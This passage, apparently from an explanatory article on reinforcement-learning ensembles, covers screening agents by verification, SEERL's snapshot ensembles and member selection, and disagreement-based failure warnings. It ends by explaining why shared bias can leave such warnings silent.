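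| Driving up a hill with a harder start and goal | 4 of 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Sending data over a congested link | 9 of 16 | 3 | 0 |

If the procedure had kept the same numbers of agents at random, the chance of keeping only good ones on all three tasks would have been about 0.02%. On two of the tasks, most agents were bad, so a vote without screening could have had a majority of bad agents. But the procedure also removed good agents, and it would not detect a fault that all the agents share.

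The screening takes a lot of computation. Amir and colleagues found the largest disagreement between two agents by joining the agents' networks into one about twice the size and using a program that can prove whether any input makes the outputs differ by a given amount. Aurora required 24,000 such checks, and 12 of them did not finish within 12 hours. Testing 1,000 random inputs instead took much less computation but sometimes left bad agents in the set.

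They averaged the surviving networks in only one experiment, in which networks learned to add two numbers from labelled examples. On unfamiliar inputs, the average of three networks had a largest error of 35.6, compared with 56.9 for the best member on that measure. Its mean error was 5.67, almost the same as the best member's 5.61, so comparing only mean errors would have missed the benefit of averaging.

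### Treating the combination as another candidate

A team can score its five agents and their vote on the same episodes, then deploy whichever does best, much as the greedy soup rule does with averaged weights. In Song, Hao and colleagues' experiment on Ms. Pac-Man, where the vote scored half as much as the best agent, this rule would almost certainly have selected the single agent.

The winner, whether it is the vote or a single agent, then needs a fresh test. Since the vote takes more computation to run, the team could require it to win by a certain margin.

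Trying every possible ensemble makes the winner's curse worse. Five agents can form 31 groups of one to five members, and ten can form 1,023. Testing them all would also take many episodes.

### SEERL: several members from one run

In *ERLP* (2020), Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues proposed a way to avoid both the extra training runs and the extra tests, and they developed it further in *SEERL* (2021). Their method saves several policies from one run, then chooses a subset using data already collected in training.

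The *learning rate* sets how far each update moves a network's weights. SEERL repeatedly raises it and lets it fall:

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\pi\,\big((t-1) \bmod C\big)}{C} + 1\right), \qquad C = \left\lceil \frac{T}{M} \right\rceil$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the highest learning rate, $T$ the number of training steps and $M$ the number of policies to save. With a million steps and five policies, each cycle lasts 200,000 steps. The policy settles as the learning rate falls, and SEERL saves it. The next high rate then pushes the weights towards a different solution. Five separate million-step runs would need five times as much experience.

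To choose the members, SEERL finds weights $w_i$ that are not negative, add up to 1 and minimise

$$J(w) = \sum_s P(s)\Big[\sum_i w_i B_i(s)\Big]^2, \qquad B_i(s) = E_i(s) - \frac{\beta}{M-1}\sum_{k \ne i}\text{KL}\big(\pi_i(s)\,\|\,\pi_k(s)\big)$$

where $P(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs. $E_i(s)$ counts actions on which policy $i$ agrees with the ensemble although its training error is above a threshold. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two policies' choices of action, and $\beta$, between 1 and 2, sets how much it counts. SEERL keeps the policies with the largest weights.

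Saphal and colleagues describe this as a balance between performance and diversity, but the formula does not always reward diversity. Because it squares the total, policies score best when their error and diversity terms cancel out. If two policies make no errors and their diversity terms are 0.2 and 2, their squared values are 0.04 and 4, so the rule selects the less diverse one.

The table compares SEERL's average scores with those of the algorithms it builds on and with SUNRISE, an ensemble method that trains several networks in parallel.

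| Compared with | Tasks | SEERL ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, 20 million steps | 15 Atari games | 15 |
| SAC | 6 simulated bodies | 5 |
| Rainbow, 100,000 steps | 15 Atari games | 14 |
| SUNRISE, 100,000 steps | 15 Atari games | 10, and one tie |

SEERL also trained four to six times faster than SUNRISE. But some of its advantage came before any voting. On Breakout, SEERL took 6 million training steps to reach a score that took A2C 20 million, so the changing learning rate seems to have improved the single policy too. The main comparisons leave out the best saved policy on its own, so they do not show how much the vote added.

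On Breakout and HalfCheetah, SEERL also beat ensembles of separately trained agents. Saphal and colleagues found that the separate agents agreed on actions so rarely that a majority vote often failed to find a good one. They then compared groups of three SEERL policies on Breakout and concluded that some diversity helps but too much hurts. Weak policies also differ a lot from good ones, so some of the harm may come from including weak policies rather than from diversity itself. Lindenberg and colleagues got good results on Breakout by averaging the value estimates of separately trained agents, so separate training does not always produce a bad ensemble.

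SEERL offers little protection when a whole run fails. If a pendulum agent never finds the upright position, all five saved policies will probably be useless. A team could reduce this risk by saving policies from two or three separate runs.

Policies that behave alike in testing can also complement each other when conditions change. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) studied policies that visited the same states and took the same actions but relied on different input features. Ensembles of these policies were more robust to changed conditions than the individual policies. A selection rule that measures diversity only in familiar situations would treat such policies as duplicates.

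### Disagreement as a warning

The agents that selection discards can also serve as monitors. The selected agent acts, the others compute what they would have done, and the system slows down or calls a person if the agents disagree strongly. This takes as much computation as a vote, unless the monitors run only every few steps.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested such a warning with five PPO agents trained from different seeds. In their version of the game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin without falling into lava. On new levels, a vote fell in about as often as an average single agent. But the agents' value estimates still held useful information. The warning score was

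$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the five estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. For agents trained on ten levels, including $\sigma$ improved predictions of a fall one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels. A one-step warning may come too late in this game, because an agent that has already jumped towards the lava cannot turn back.

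Römer and colleagues obtained more useful warnings from robot policies trained by imitation. They fine-tuned two copies of one pretrained policy on the same data in different orders, then measured how differently the copies turned random noise into an action. They set the alarm threshold using only successful episodes. *Balanced accuracy* (the mean of the shares of failures and successes correctly identified) averaged 72% across simulated and real tasks, compared with 64% for the best alternative.

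The alarm stayed silent in 81% of successful episodes, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. If 50 of 1,000 episodes fail, it would catch about 32 of them and go off falsely about 180 times. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the robot only pauses, but not if each one calls a person.

On the real robot, four copies raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%. Slightly changing one policy's weights at random, instead of training a second copy, gave 68% and increased the time per decision by only 17%. A single champion can therefore also provide a warning, though a weaker one. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) also estimates uncertainty from one trained policy, and stores about 1% as many extra parameters as an ensemble. However, trained ensembles detected failures better on one of the paper's two groups of simulated tasks.

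Disagreement between agents is not always a sign of danger, since two pendulum agents may both be about to succeed even if one would start its swing to the left and the other to the right.

### Why the alarm can stay silent

Disagreement reveals only errors that differ between members. The survey by Song and colleagues gives the expected squared error of an average of $N$ predictions as

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{N}\,\text{var} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\text{covar}$$

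The bias is the members' average error, the variance measures how much each prediction varies with its training, and the covariance measures how much the predictions vary together. If all members have the same bias, their expected spread around the average is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)(\text{var} - \text{covar})$$

The bias does not appear in this expression, and a larger covariance makes the spread smaller. With five members, a bias of 2, a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3, the expected squared error is 7.2 but the spread is only 0.8.

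In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) found this problem in networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. Three networks with different seeds predicted how a simulated T-shaped block would move when pushed. Under familiar conditions, their disagreement correlated fairly well with the errors of their one-step predictions (rank correlation 0.56). When the networks predicted many steps ahead from their own predictions, the correlation fell to almost zero.

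Khan and Šiljak then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its previous level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its previous level. An alarm set to a 5% false-alarm rate went off in only 2% of these trials. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

None of the three networks used the block's response to earlier pushes, so none could detect that the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak therefore do not expect a more varied ensemble to solve the problem. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar limit with five seeds of a related network. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 in situations that a trained policy tends to reach, but an inconclusive 0.027 in situations reached by random behaviour.

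Khan and Šiljak got a better warning by comparing each prediction with what happened next. The gap between the two roughly doubled on the slippery floor. The check does not require an ensemble, so a champion with one prediction network could use it too, but the warning comes only after the robot has acted.
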